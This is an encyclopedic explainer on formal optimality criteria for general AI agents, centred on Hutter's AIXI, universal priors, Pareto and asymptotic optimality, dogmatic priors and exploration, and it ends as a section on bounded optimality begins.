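# Optimality criteria for physically implemented artificial general intelligence

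## What it means to call an agent optimal

An optimality criterion is a definition of the best possible agent. In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it toward some goal, such as a chess program or a warehouse robot. Such definitions matter most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can handle roughly the range of tasks a person can, because nobody can list in advance the tasks it will meet. The best-known definition comes from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who in 2000 described an ideal agent called AIXI. AIXI has unlimited computing power and is separate from the world it acts on, but a physical AGI will run on finite hardware that is part of the world and that the world can slow down, alter or break.

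### Agents, environments and value

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. In each cycle, the agent sends an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each possible action, after any history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward comes from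 either a human supervisor or a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

The aim of getting as much reward as possible is imprecise until we specify how much future rewards count. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) imagine two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. The other spends 80 cycles exploring, at an average of 0.2 per cycle, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by 90 to 36. Their totals are equal after 640 cycles, and the explorer stays ahead from then on.

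The usual device is discounting: a reward $i$ steps ahead counts for only $\gamma^i$ of its face value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 that is ten steps away is worth $0.7 \times 0.95^{10} \approx 0.42$ now, and at a hundred steps it is worth about 0.004. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ is its expected discounted reward,

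$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{i} r_i\right), \qquad \Gamma = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{i},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward in cycle $i$. Dividing by $\Gamma$ keeps the value between 0 and 1 as long as each reward is.

A playground slide example from the same paper illustrates the definition. At the foot of the slide, the agent can rest or climb. Resting gives a reward of 1/16. Climbing gives no reward, but in the next cycle the agent slides down whatever it does and receives a reward of 1. Take $\gamma = 1/2$, so that $\Gamma = 1$. (Legg and Hutter build the halving into the rewards themselves, which is equivalent.) Always resting has a value of 1/16, while climbing at every chance has a value of $1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + \dots = 1/3$. Climbing is therefore optimal, but an agent that considers only the next reward would rest. The optimal policy also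 depends on the discount factor. In general, the value of climbing is $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$, which is less than 1/16 when $\gamma < 1/15$, so resting is optimal in that range.

### The five choices in an optimality criterion

With one known environment and a fixed discount factor, "optimal" means "has the highest value". Hutter remarks that assuming a completely known, deterministic environment trivialises the whole problem. The problem gets hard when the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. Leike states the general task as choosing a policy that does well in any environment of some class, and deliberately leaves open how to trade more reward in one environment against less in another. A criterion has to settle five things to determine that trade-off.

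An optimality criterion has to specify which candidates it compares. Usually these are policies, so two programs that always act alike count as one agent, even if one answers in a second and the other takes a century. A criterion can instead compare programs, in which case their speed and length can matter. For a physical machine, it can also compare starting configurations of hardware and memory, since the environment may alter the program the designer installed.

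An optimality criterion has to specify which worlds count and how much weight each gets. Suppose a second playground has a broken slide. Resting still gives a reward of 1/16 and climbing still gives nothing, but sliding down now gives nothing too. A policy that is excellent in one playground can be worthless in the other, so which policy is optimal depends on which playgrounds the criterion includes and the probability it assigns to each.

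Calling an agent optimal also requires a measure of success. The standard measure is discounted reward, but Leike also studies knowledge-seeking agents, which ignore reward and maximise the information they expect to gain about their environment. Such an agent would climb the slide once to find out whether it works, and would then have no reason to prefer either action.

An optimality criterion may or may not take into account the computation an agent needs. Hutter's AIXI*tl*, a computable relative of AIXI, illustrates the difference. Hutter presents it as superior to every program of at most $l$ bits that uses at most $t$ units of computing time, but AIXI*tl* itself needs time of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. When the other programs are limited to 100 bits, that is about $10^{30}$ times the computing time they are allowed. The result is real, but it doesn't hold AIXI*tl* to the same time limit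 as the other programs. Bounded optimality avoids this problem by including the machine in the definition. A program is boundedly optimal if it is the best program for a particular machine in a particular set of environments.

The remaining choice is how to turn many values into one verdict. Here are three policies for the two playgrounds, again with $\gamma = 1/2$:

| Policy | Working slide | Broken slide | Average at equal odds |
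|---|---|---|---|
| Always rest | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Always climb | 0.333 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Climb once, go on only if it pays, otherwise rest | 0.333 | 0.016 | 0.174 |

The experimenting policy has the highest average value when the chance of a working slide is above about 15 per cent; below that, resting has the higher average. Resting is best in the worst case because it never earns less than 0.063. Pareto optimality requires only that no rival do at least as well in every environment and strictly better in one. This rules out always climbing but does not decide between the other two policies. Asymptotic optimality requires the value of future rewards to approach the best attainable value over time. The experimenting policy meets this requirement because it acts correctly in either playground from the third cycle onward. A policy that rests for a million cycles before first trying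 the ladder also meets it, so asymptotic optimality implies little about performance at any particular time.

The verdicts differ even though nobody disputes the arithmetic in the table, so "optimal" means little until all five choices are stated.

### The universal prior and AIXI

Hutter includes every environment that a computer program could simulate, in a slightly widened sense of "simulate", which is as broad a class as he could reasonably choose. If programs can simulate every physical process, as most scientists suppose, then the class includes the real world. The environments must still be weighted, and the weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many environments.

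The solution gives more weight to simpler objects. The reference machine $U$ is a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ output $x$. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long string of coin flips almost always has high complexity. An object of complexity $K$ gets the weight $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit of program length halves the weight.

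Ray Solomonoff, who founded this theory of prediction in the 1960s, put the same idea in terms of chance. Feed $U$ random bits as its program. The probability that its output begins with the string $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,x \sqsubseteq U(p)} 2^{-|p|},$$

where the sum takes in each program $p$ whose output starts with $x$, and $|p|$ is the length of $p$. This is Solomonoff's universal prior. It explains why 10 seems the right continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ gives the same four numbers and then 58, but a program for it is longer than one for $2k$, so it starts with a smaller weight. For an agent the programs must also read the agent's actions as they go along, and otherwise nothing changes.

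AIXI is the policy that maximises expected reward under this prior. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes a slightly simplified version in one line. In cycle $k$ of a life of $m$ cycles, the agent takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \big[r_k + \dots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-|q|}.$$

Here $e_i$ is the percept of cycle $i$, which includes the reward $r_i$, and the index $1{:}m$ denotes the sequence from cycle 1 to cycle $m$. The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a possible program for the environment, and $|q|$ is its length. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that, given the actions $a_{1:m}$, produce exactly the percepts $e_{1:m}$. Programs that fail to reproduce the percepts already observed drop out of the sum, and AIXI learns only through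 this elimination. Noisy environments need no special treatment, because each is a mixture of deterministic ones.

The square bracket holds the reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The rest of the line is the planning calculation. The sum over $e_m$ averages over the possible last percepts, and the maximum over $a_m$ picks the best last action. These two steps repeat for each earlier cycle back to the present, where $\arg\max$ returns the action itself instead of its value. The maxima and sums must alternate because the agent sees each percept before choosing the next action. Even with two actions, four percepts and 20 cycles, there are about $10^{18}$ futures to consider, and each requires a sum over infinitely many programs.

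Like the experimenting policy on the slide, AIXI explores whenever it expects the information to bring in more reward later than it loses now, so it needs no separate rule for exploration. The designer chooses only the reference machine, the lifetime, and the sets of possible actions and percepts.

### The sense in which AIXI comes first

Legg and Hutter turned the same weighting into a measure. They begin with an informal definition, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and formalise it as

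$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, a bound that replaces discounting, and $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment $\mu$. The Legg–Hutter intelligence of a policy is its average value over these environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after each observation scores higher.

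AIXI has the highest score of all because the measure is expected reward under the universal prior, and AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises that reward. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), explains that AIXI earns the most reward on average across environments weighted by that prior, though not in every environment.

Legg and Hutter use an example to show that an agent can be optimal on average and still fail in a particular environment. A questioner points to twenty $10 notes, one after another, and asks "Yes or No?" each time. Answering "Yes" wins the note. By the thirteenth round any sensible player, including an agent that is optimal on average, says "Yes", but in that round the questioner shoots dead anyone who does. A fool who had noticed no pattern might have answered "No" and lived.

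AIXI therefore ranks first almost by definition. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the measure derives from an ordering of agents that Hutter designed to reflect the AIXI equations. The more substantial claim is that this average is the right one to care about, and that depends on the choice of reference machine. Changing the machine alters every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator program. Legg and Hutter expect that number to be small for reasonable machines. But a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million, and Leike later showed how badly AIXI can behave under an unlucky choice of machine.

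*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost entirely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex. This happens under any weighting with a finite total, so it isn't a mistake by Legg and Hutter. But it makes a high score weak evidence of how well an agent would perform in any one complex world, including ours.

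### Degrees of incomputability

Nobody can run AIXI, but mathematicians distinguish degrees of "cannot", and the degree matters for whether an ideal is any use to an engineer.

A quantity is computable if some program can compute it to any requested accuracy and then halt. It is lower semicomputable if some program produces a series of estimates that only rise and that approach the true value, with no indication of how far below it they still are. Solomonoff's prior is lower semicomputable. It can be estimated by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight to a total once its output begins with $x$. The total only grows, but a program that has printed nothing so far may still add to it later, and no general method can rule that out.

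Limit computable quantities are one step further from being computable. Some program's estimates still approach the right answer, but they may rise and fall on the way. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares such a program to an anytime algorithm, which you can stop at any point to take its current answer. That answer will be close to correct if the program has run long enough, but you don't know whether it has. Predictions from Solomonoff's prior are limit computable and not in any easier class, because the probability of the next symbol is a ratio of two rising totals, and such a ratio can rise or fall. Beyond this level, an ordinary computer cannot approach the answer without a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can determine whether any given program ever stops.

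Leike and Hutter argue that a perfect agent should at least be limit computable, because an ideal that no program can approach cannot guide practical research. This is a reasonable requirement, but AIXI in its original form does not meet it. Hutter had described AIXI as limit computable, but Leike and Hutter proved that the version with an infinite future is not. One cause is Hutter's definition of value over an infinite future, which they could repair. The other is ties between actions. If two actions have exactly equal value, either is optimal, but a program's estimates of their values may keep changing order forever, so it never settles on an action. An agent that only has to come within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best value avoids this problem, and Leike and Hutter showed that such a version of AIXI is limit computable.

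### Outside the game and inside it

All of this rests on two idealisations, the first of which is unlimited computation. Leike admits this is unrealistic but defends it as a way to isolate the deeper problems, because enough computing power makes chess trivial but learning an unknown environment is still difficult.

The other assumption is that the agent is separate from its environment. In Hutter's original model, the agent and environment are two Turing machines joined by two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each has a private work tape that the other cannot reach, so nothing in the environment can erase the agent's memory, edit its program or cut its power. An agent modelled this way is called dualistic. Leike considers the assumption accurate for a program that plays chess or Go but often false for agents in the real world, which are part of their environment and "computed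 by" it. Such agents are called embedded.

The two idealisations also conflict. AIXI considers only environments that are at least lower semicomputable, but AIXI itself is harder to compute than that. Meulemans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that an environment containing a second AIXI therefore falls outside the first one's hypothesis class, so none of the hypotheses the first one considers is true. Genewein and colleagues note that, for the same reason, AIXI cannot model itself as part of the world.

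*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey, gives the standard account of the difference using two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei. Emmy is part of the real world she acts in. She has no clearly defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her world, she can reason about and change herself, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her.

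Demski and Garrabrant sort Emmy's difficulties into four overlapping problems. Her world-models have to fit inside her head, which is much smaller than the world, so none of her hypotheses can describe the world completely. Ordinary Bayesian learning starts from a list of complete hypotheses and rules out the ones that fail, so it is not obvious how she could begin to use it. When Emmy improves herself or builds a successor, she also faces a delegation problem, because she must get something more intelligent than she is to keep pursuing her goals. A related danger is that a powerful search for good plans may produce parts of Emmy that are themselves optimisers, with aims that differ from hers.

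The remaining problem concerns choice itself, and it affects the formula for AIXI. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to results and look for the input with the best output. Emmy has no such function, because her decision is itself a fact about the world and only one of her possible actions will ever happen. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, she must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. She should take the ten. But if she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will, the probability of her taking the five is zero, and the standard calculation of what she would get by taking it divides by zero.

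## Optimality criteria for agents with unlimited computation

Alexei has none of Emmy's difficulties, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of optimal play even for him when he doesn't know which game he is playing. Most proposed criteria are either unattainable or so weak that a useless agent can satisfy them.

### The true environment and its traps

The obvious criterion is that the agent achieves the highest possible value in the true environment after every history. Each environment has a policy that does this, but the designer must already know the environment to identify that policy.

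Learning doesn't always close the gap. Leike uses an example of Hutter's with two environments. In one, going left on the first step leads to a reward of 0 in every cycle from then on, and going right leads to a reward of 1. In the other, the rewards are swapped. The literature calls these two outcomes hell and heaven. The agent can't know beforehand which environment it is in, and by the time it finds out, its actions no longer affect its reward.

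Hell is the extreme case of a trap, a low-reward situation that no later action can escape. Traps rule out a standard guarantee of reinforcement learning theory. The guarantee concerns regret, which is how much less reward an agent gets than the best policy for its environment would. Researchers usually call a class of environments learnable if some agent's regret grows more slowly than time in every environment in the class, so that its average loss per step approaches zero. In Hutter's example, an agent that goes left has a regret of $m$ after $m$ steps in one environment and 0 in the other. Going right swaps these values, and tossing a coin gives an expected regret of $m/2$ in both. The class of all computable environments contains this pair, so it isn't learnable in the usual sense.

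### Every policy is Pareto optimal

If no policy can be best in every environment, a more modest criterion is Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that AIXI is Pareto optimal. AIXI maximises a weighted average of value across environments, and every environment has a positive weight. A policy that did at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in one would therefore have a higher average, which is impossible.

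Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary but not sufficient condition. Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the criterion rules out no policy in that class.

For example, the experimenting policy dominated always climbing when there were only two playgrounds. Suppose there is also a third, which looks exactly like the broken one for two cycles, while both policies climb, slide down and receive no reward. In the third cycle the experimenter rests, and it never receives a reward there. An agent that climbs again instead receives 1 in that cycle and every later one. With $\gamma = 1/2$, always climbing is worth 1/4 in this playground and experimenting is worth 0, so the experimenter no longer dominates.

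Leike and Hutter's proof does this for any policy $\pi$ and any supposed superior:

1. Suppose a rival does at least as well as $\pi$ everywhere and better somewhere. Then the two policies must act differently at some point, after a history that both of them can reach.
2. Take the first such history and build an environment that replays its percepts exactly.
3. At the point where the policies part, the environment pays 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever if it takes any other.
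4. In this environment $\pi$ has a higher value than the rival, which contradicts the first step.

Leike and Hutter call the constructed world a "buddy environment". It stores only one finite history and one action, so it is computable even when $\pi$ isn't. It also needs only finitely many states, so the result holds for much smaller classes than the class of all computable environments. An agent that ignores its percepts is also Pareto optimal.

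### Balanced Pareto optimality depends on the weights

Hutter also proposed a stricter version, which lets gains in some environments make up for losses in others. A policy $\pi$ is balanced Pareto optimal if, for every rival $\tilde\pi$,

$$\sum_{\nu} w_\nu \left(V^{\pi}_{\nu} - V^{\tilde\pi}_{\nu}\right) \ge 0,$$

where $w_\nu$ is the weight of environment $\nu$. The weights act as exchange rates. Suppose a rival to such a policy gives up 0.0001 of value in one environment to do better in another whose shortest program is ten bits longer. The second environment has about a thousandth of the weight of the first, so the rival can gain up to about 0.1 there.

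This criterion is not trivial. Rearranging the sum shows that $\pi$ must have the highest weighted average value of all policies, or equivalently the highest Legg–Hutter intelligence. AIXI therefore satisfies it, but only for the weights that AIXI itself uses, which depend on the reference machine.

This dependence does limited harm to pure prediction. When Solomonoff's prior predicts a computable sequence of bits, the number of mistakes never exceeds a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. This bound is finite for every reference machine, but *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that it can be arbitrarily large for a particular sequence.

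Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no comparable protection against a bad prior. A predictor sees the next bit whether or not it guessed correctly, so it always receives the evidence that would correct its prior, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its prior makes an action look terrible, the agent avoids it and never collects the evidence that would change its estimate.

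### The indifference prior and the dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter constructed two universal priors that make AIXI behave badly. Both give every environment a positive weight, as a universal prior must.

The indifference prior applies to an agent that cares only about its first $m$ cycles. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. The new reference machine treats the first $m$ bits of every program as a key. Wherever the key has a 1, the machine flips the agent's action in that cycle before passing it to the rest of the program. Under a universal prior, the bits of a program are independent and uniformly random, so the rest of the program receives a random action whatever the agent chose. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward and is optimal, so AIXI's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties.

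Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural. It has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and the trick fails once the agent's lifetime is longer than $m$.

The dogmatic prior has no such limit on lifetime. Start with any universal prior $\xi$ and any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish. Then define an environment $\nu$ that generates percepts exactly as $\xi$ does for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. At the first deviation, $\nu$ pays 0 forever. The new prior mixes the two:

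$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

Adding an environment to a universal prior in this way always gives another universal prior. (The shares can sum to less than 1, and the calculation rescales them.)

Take $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The share of $\nu$ is $1/1.1$, or about 0.91, and the share of $\xi$ is $0.1/1.1$, or about 0.09. While the agent obeys $\pi$, both components predict the same percepts with the same probabilities, so no observation can shift these shares. Now compare the agent's two options:

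- Deviating is worth 0 if $\nu$ is right and at most 1 if $\xi$ is right, so its expected value is at most $0.91 \times 0 + 0.09 \times 1 \approx 0.09$.
- Obeying is worth the same under both components, so its expected value is whatever $\xi$ predicts for $\pi$.

As long as that prediction is above 0.1, obeying is the only optimal action. The agent disobeys only when it expects so little from obeying that it has almost nothing to lose. Leike and Hutter compare the result to an ideology that the agent follows for fear of hell.

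The designer can set the threshold $\varepsilon$ as low as they like. If an agent expects 1/16 from resting beside the slide, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would not guarantee that it stays there, because 1/16 is less than 0.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, deviating is worth at most 0.048, so the agent rests forever, even though the slide might be worth 1/3.

Leike and Hutter's figures for the translator programs suggest that the dogmatic prior does not require an especially contrived reference machine. A translator that runs the original machine's programs on the dogmatic machine needs at most $\lceil -\log_2 \varepsilon \rceil$ bits, which is 4 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The translator in the other direction has to describe the original machine, the policy and $\varepsilon$, but this description can be short if the policy is simple. A short translator is therefore weak evidence that two machines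 produce similar agents.

The failures also occur in easy tasks. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI with this prior then averages 1/3 per bit, which is worse than guessing at random. Given a row of slot machines, it can stay forever on any machine that pays something. An agent that maximizes only the next reward avoids the failure in the prediction task, because threats about later rewards do not affect its choices. The argument otherwise applies to Bayesian reinforcement learners in general.

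### Foolish agents with high scores

The first consequence of these priors for Legg–Hutter intelligence is that AIXI can imitate any computable policy arbitrarily closely. With discounting, only a finite number of steps matter much, so a small enough $\varepsilon$ keeps AIXI following the policy through those steps.

The same feature lets computable policies come close to any achievable score. A program can store AIXI's actions for the first $k$ steps in a table and act arbitrarily afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.95, the rewards after step 90 carry less than one per cent of the total weight, so a program with a 90-step table scores within 0.01 of AIXI. Such a program exists, although its table would be astronomically long and there is no general method for filling it in.

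A program can equally well store the actions of AIXI's opposite, the agent that minimises expected reward. Make that program the dogma of an AIXI, and this AIXI will score close to the lowest possible intelligence on the original scale. (The lowest score is slightly above 0 because some environments pay 1 whatever the agent does.)

Changing the scale instead of the agent can also give an ordinary AIXI a low score. If the scale puts nearly all its weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven, AIXI scores close to 0, while any policy with a different first action scores close to 1.

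In the same way, every computable policy has some universal prior under which its score is close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that does nothing.

Genewein and colleagues describe universal AI as the theoretically well understood endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. Leike and Hutter's results don't contradict the mathematics behind that description. But each reference machine defines a different AIXI, and the AIXI defined by one machine can score near the bottom of the intelligence scale defined by another. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

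### Self-optimising policies and the long run

Since the prior has a strong influence at the start, a designer might require only that the agent do well eventually. Hutter formalises this idea as a self-optimising policy, whose average reward over a life of $m$ cycles approaches the best possible average as $m$ grows, in every environment of the class.

He proved that if a class of environments allows any self-optimising policy, then the policy that maximises expected reward under a prior over that class (the Bayesian policy) is self-optimising too. A policy's shortfall is the difference between the best possible value and the policy's own value. The Bayesian policy has the highest weighted average value, so its weighted shortfall is no larger than any other policy's. Because shortfalls are never negative, its shortfall in the true environment is at most the self-optimising policy's weighted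 shortfall divided by the weight of that environment. If the weight is 1/1000 and the self-optimising policy's weighted shortfall is 0.00001 per cycle, then the Bayesian policy loses at most 0.01 per cycle. As the self-optimising policy's shortfall goes to zero, so does the Bayesian policy's.

The theorem does not apply to AIXI's own class, because that class includes both versions of heaven and hell, and no policy achieves the best average in both. For the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal and none is self-optimising, although *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* lists both properties among AIXI's good ones.

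Asymptotic optimality is more forgiving. It compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's present situation onward, so it doesn't count mistakes that are already beyond repair. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, distinguish two forms. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\mu$ of the class,

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

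where $h_t$ is the agent's actual history up to time $t$ and $V^*_\mu$ is the best value attainable from there. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of these shortfalls over time goes to zero. The weak form permits infinitely many serious mistakes, provided that they take up a vanishing fraction of the agent's life.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that, given a computable discount function, no deterministic policy achieves the strong form in all computable environments. Their proof uses two actions, "up" and "down", and runs as follows for a discount factor of 0.95.

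In the first environment, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must eventually stop taking down six times in a row, because at the start of each such run its value is at most 0.37 instead of 0.5. Let $T$ be a time after which it never does so again. The second environment is identical until $T$. After $T$, the sixth consecutive down gives a reward of 1, and so does every later down. The policy never takes down six times in a row after $T$, so it sees the same percepts as in the first environment and never gets a reward above 1/2. Always choosing down would have a value of $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$, so the policy's value remains about 0.27 too low forever.

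The conflict is between exploring and exploiting. To be optimal in the first environment, the policy has to stop exploring, and it can then fail to detect a change in the world.

Lattimore and Hutter also showed that no computable deterministic policy achieves even the weak form. For any such policy, the environment can be a program that runs the policy to compute its next action and gives a reward of 1 only for a different action. The policy then gets no reward, while the best attainable value is 1. They doubt that this matters much in practice, because such an environment is roughly as complex as the agent and the world is not usually adversarial, but they note that other learning agents could be a harder case.

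### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it isn't. His argument, as Leike presents it, starts with an environment $\mu$ that gives the agent a reward of 1/2 for each step it stays put. Exploring sends the agent down a corridor with no reward. The corridor gets longer with time, so an agent entering it at step $t$ has a value of at most $1/t$.

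Suppose AIXI entered the corridor infinitely often. AIXI learns to estimate the value of its own policy correctly, so its estimate at those times would have to approach zero. But $\mu$ is deterministic and fits everything AIXI has seen, so its weight never falls below its prior weight $w$. Under $\mu$, staying put is worth 1/2, so AIXI's estimate of the best available value can't fall below $w/2$. This is a contradiction, so AIXI must stop exploring at some time $t_0$.

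In an environment that matches $\mu$ until $t_0$ and then gives reward 1 for the exploratory action, AIXI still doesn't explore, so it receives 1/2 less than the optimal reward in every later cycle. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", where the agent settles on a strategy because further exploration no longer seems worthwhile. Unlike the argument from the dogmatic prior, this one applies to every universal prior, not just those with a badly chosen reference machine.

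The remedy is for the agent to explore more than it would if it only maximized expected reward. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, calculates at each step how much information about the environment it can expect to gain by exploring. If the amount is above a threshold, BayesExp follows the most informative policy for a full effective horizon, the number of steps that accounts for nearly all the weight it gives to future rewards. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would. The threshold falls slowly to zero, so BayesExp never stops exploring for good. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, contrasts these bursts of exploration with the common practice of occasionally taking a random action. The bursts matter because a single exploratory step would reveal nothing about a reward that appears only after the agent chooses "down" six times in a row.

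BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, for any universal prior, if the effective horizon grows more slowly than time. Some limit on the horizon's growth is necessary. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, each proper exploration takes up a fixed fraction of the time elapsed so far, and no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.

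Randomness makes the strong form possible. Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof relies on a definite time after which the policy stops exploring, and a random policy need not have one. For example, an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores about 14 times on average in its first million steps, and it keeps exploring forever, though less and less often.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) used this idea in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* to build an agent called Inq. It considers exploratory expeditions of every length and joins each with a probability that depends on the information it expects to gain. Its prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring goes to zero. With probability 1, Inq's value approaches the best attainable value in every computable environment,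 provided the agent doesn't become ever more farsighted. According to *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), the simpler method of taking random exploratory steps works only in a much more restricted set of environments.

Extra exploration can greatly reduce expected reward, which AIXI maximises. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. Leike proved that this method's expected shortfall goes to zero in every computable environment, but he also gives an example in which it does badly. The agent has 1,001 slot machines. The first pays 0.999 every time, an unknown one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 plays, a Bayesian agent stays with the first machine and earns about 1 less in total than it would have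 on the best machine, while Thompson sampling searches for the best machine and earns about 500 less.

Asymptotic optimality also has a defect that exploration cannot fix. Lattimore and Hutter observe that an agent that enters hell counts as optimal from then on, because every policy earns nothing there. In the heaven-and-hell environments, every policy is asymptotically optimal from the second step. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions even when, by its own estimate, they are very likely to lose reward or be dangerous.

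### What can be said for AIXI

AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value in every computable environment, even with a dogmatic prior. This counts in AIXI's favor, since it starts with no specific knowledge of its environment. But the guarantee covers only the policy AIXI follows, and with a dogmatic prior it never learns how much reward it would have received by acting otherwise.

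Restricting the environments gives stronger results. A Markov decision process is an environment in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. Hutter calls such a process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often, so no state is a permanent trap. Self-optimising policies exist for this class. One of them acts at random for a while, estimates how the environment works, and then follows the best policy for that estimate. In a life of a million cycles, about ten thousand random cycles are enough to make the average loss a modest multiple of 1/100. By Hutter's theorem, a Bayesian agent with a prior over this class is also self-optimising.

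With discounting, though, the result requires an effective horizon that grows without limit. Under the usual geometric discounting with a factor of 0.95, an agent that ignores the last one per cent of the weight always looks about 90 steps ahead. If a reward at step $k$ instead has weight $1/k^2$, the agent looks about 99,000 steps ahead at step 1,000, and exploring sacrifices little reward compared with what it might gain. Leike notes that when the horizon stays bounded, a dogmatic prior can lock in a Bayesian agent even in ergodic environments. He also proved that if an environment allows recovery from mistakes and the discounting is suitable, asymptotic optimality in expectation implies that regret grows more slowly than time. These guarantees assume that the environment has no traps, which is a substantial assumption for a physical robot that a fall could destroy.

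The remaining defence is that the bad priors come from unnatural machines and that a sensible designer would choose a natural one. This would not answer Orseau, whose result holds for every universal prior, but it could rule out dogmatic priors. However, "natural" is hard to define. Markus Müller made the most serious attempt, in 2010. He imagined a random walk among universal machines, in which the probability of moving from one machine to another depends on how short a program the first needs to simulate the second. The walk would often visit machines that many others can simulate with short programs, and the long-run frequencies would provide an impartial weighting. But he proved that the walk has no stable long-run frequencies.

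Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translators to and from some reference machine, but they point out that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* partly addresses this with a constraint. If some class of machines is especially suitable for induction, its members must not be free to give arbitrary weights to other universal machines or mixtures. The constraint is sensible because the dogmatic prior relies on that freedom, but it doesn't select a machine.

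Choosing a natural machine would still not explain why simplicity should determine the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by performance across many environments, as Legg and Hutter do, but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, as a basis for the measure. This objection is harder to answer for an agent than for a predictor, because an agent may never see the evidence that would correct its initial preferences among hypotheses.

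## The best program for a given machine

The criteria in the previous section rank policies, and a policy doesn't specify how long the agent takes to choose its next action. This omission doesn't matter for an agent with unlimited computation, but it does for a physical agent, because the world keeps changing while the agent thinks. An essay on Edge, a website for writing by scientists, gives the example of pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car. The decision to do so is of little use if it takes more than a few seconds to reach.

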